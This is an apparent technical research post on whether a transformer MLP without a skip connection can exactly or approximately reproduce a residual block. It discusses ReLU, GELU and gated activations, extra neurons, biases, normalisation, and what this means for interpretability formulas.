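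GELU has no creases, so the proof instead uses a theorem about functions that each vary in only one direction. When their directions differ, such functions can cancel only if they are polynomials. The symmetric part of GELU is not a polynomial, so the neurons must again match one by one.

### Why almost no weights satisfy the condition

For a single neuron in one dimension, the condition is that the input weight times the output weight equals −1. The pairs of weights that satisfy this condition form a curve with zero area in the plane, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of satisfying it.

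The absolute value function is an example that misses the curve. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) uses the identity

$$|x| = x + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

to show that ReLU blocks with skips can fold space in ways that need a non-monotonic activation when there is no skip. The neuron's weights multiply to −2. One ReLU neuron without a skip can't produce $|x|$, because its output is zero on one side of the origin.

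In $d$ dimensions, the condition consists of $d^2$ equations for each choice of $S$. A ReLU MLP the size of the one in the modulo-113 addition model, with $d = 128$, would have to satisfy 16,384 equations at once. The weights that satisfy the equations for a given $S$ have zero volume, and because there are only finitely many choices of $S$ ($2^N$), their union also has zero volume. Making both MLPs wider adds more choices of $S$ but removes none of the equations.

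Conversely, the same reasoning shows that almost no skipless ReLU or GELU MLP equals a block with a skip and the same number of neurons. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) concluded that a skip gives an MLP access to different functions rather than simply more of them in *$W_K, W_V$ is Probably All You Need*, an earlier paper that contains the ReLU result.

A set of volume zero can still lie close to many weights. Take two ReLU neurons with

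$$W_{\text{up}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{down}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product differs from $-I$ in one entry, so the theorem rules out an exact replacement. But flipping both neurons gives an MLP whose first output is wrong by only $0.1\,x_2$ and whose second output is correct. In general, the error after flipping $S$ is $(I + W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\,W_{\text{up}}[S,:])\,x$. Training could move the weights towards making this error small, and an argument about random weights can't rule that out.

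### How many extra neurons are enough

A skipless MLP can always reproduce the skip with $2d$ extra ReLU or GELU neurons. Two neurons with opposite signs can carry each coordinate, because $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$ for both activations. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses the same construction to cancel an unwanted skip, adding $2d$ ReLU neurons that output $-x$.

Mijoski and Karbevski need only $d$ extra neurons because they reuse existing ones. Suppose a neuron receives the input $z = w^\top x$ and writes $u\,\sigma(z)$. They split it into two neurons with opposite input weights, which do the same work and also add a linear term:

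$$u\,\sigma(z) + q\,z = (u + q)\,\sigma(z) - q\,\sigma(-z)$$

The vector $q$ is arbitrary. Splitting $d$ neurons that read independent directions gives $d$ such terms, which are enough to build $x$. In the $|x|$ example, splitting $2\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$ with $q = -1$ gives $\text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $|x|$ without a skip.

For almost all weights, absorbing the skip exactly requires $d$ extra neurons, which is 25% more with the usual $N = 4d$. *RMNet* (2021) had already used a similar method to remove skips from trained image networks without changing their output. It adds as many channels as the block has inputs. In standard residual image networks those inputs are never negative, so a ReLU passes them on unchanged.

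### Biases and normalisation

The theorems assume MLPs without biases, and this matters for gated MLPs. If a neuron's gate has zero weights and a fixed bias $c$, the neuron computes $\text{SiLU}(c)$ times a linear function of $x$. With $d$ extra neurons of this kind, a SwiGLU MLP can absorb the skip connection exactly. The claim that no width is enough therefore holds only without biases, and the proof does not show whether a gated MLP with biases can absorb the skip at equal width.

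Mijoski and Karbevski describe their gated results as covering every activation in current frontier language models, but OpenAI's open models are an exception. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models' SwiGLU as unconventional, with clamping and a residual connection. In the code of a compressed release, *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, the MLPs have biases, and each neuron multiplies its gate by $1 + z$ instead of $z$. The 1 adds the gate itself to the usual product, so the output contains a linear term near zero and the argument from squares no longer applies.

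*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) mostly answers the question for ReLU MLPs with biases. One of its lemmas implies that, for typical weights, a skipless MLP again needs $d$ extra neurons, even if it only has to match the block within a bounded region. This requires the region to contain part of every neuron's crease. If $d$ neurons were inactive throughout the region, they could be replaced with neurons that carry the skip, and the MLP would need no extra ones.

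The theorems also leave out normalisation, which makes absorption harder. In a pre-norm model, the streams (3, 1) and (6, 2) give the MLP practically identical inputs, because they point in the same direction. Any MLP therefore gives both the same output, but with the skip, the block's two outputs differ by (3, 1). The skip carries the stream's length, which normalisation removes from the MLP's input, so the MLP can't recover it whatever its activation, biases or number of neurons.

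### Approximation and depth

Karbevski and Mijoski tested how closely an MLP can approximate a target function when its skip connection adds the wrong linear term. The target was a random GELU MLP plus $Zx - x$, where $Z$ is a random matrix. They trained a second MLP of the same width, with an ordinary skip, to match it. Because the skip adds $x$, the trained MLP had to approximate the first MLP plus $Zx - 2x$. With 256 to 768 dimensions, the relative error was 4% to 6%, compared with 11% to 14% for the best single matrix.

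An MLP therefore seems able to approximately absorb its skip connection without added width, at least for one block with random weights. The single matrix's score also shows that the target was already mostly linear. The experiment does not show how the errors would build up over dozens of blocks, or how well the method would work on a trained model's weights.

For stacks of ReLU or GELU blocks, even whether MLPs without skips can match the stack exactly is an open question. A ReLU or GELU MLP without a skip can have a non-zero Jacobian at the origin, so comparing Jacobians there doesn't rule out a match. The whole stack might also be possible to match when the individual blocks are not, because two stacks can have the same final output but different intermediate outputs.

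The nearest result for deep networks is by Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026). *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* proves that, for typical polynomial activations of degree five or more, the function a residual network computes almost always determines its weights uniquely, at any depth. The theorem compares networks with skips only to one another, not to networks without them, and it doesn't cover ReLU or GELU, which aren't polynomials. Its residual blocks also lack the second matrix that a transformer's MLP applies after the activation. With that matrix, the MLP's neurons can be reordered without changing the function, so the function doesn't determine the weights uniquely.

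### What follows for a formula without the skip

Exact ways of rewriting a transformer do exist, but they keep the skip. Without normalisation, one can multiply every stream vector by an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjust the weights to compensate:

$$Q\big(x + \text{MLP}(x)\big) = Qx + Q\,W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,Q^{-1}\,Qx\big)$$

The skip now carries $Qx$, and the model's output stays the same. Dropping the skip, by contrast, changes the function, and for almost all weights, no other weights at the same width can restore it. The shortened formula for modular addition therefore approximates the logits on 12,769 particular inputs and is not an equivalent description of the block.

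The theorems concern equality for every possible $x$, so they allow such an approximation to be good, or even exact, on the much narrower range of inputs that a real MLP receives. The contradiction in the proof for gated MLPs arises near zero, and after normalisation the inputs are normally far from zero.

If an analyst cares only about the logits, the term to absorb is $W_U x$ instead of $x$. The theorems don't estimate how much dropping this term changes the logits, since the proof for gated MLPs is the same for $0.001x$ as for $x$.
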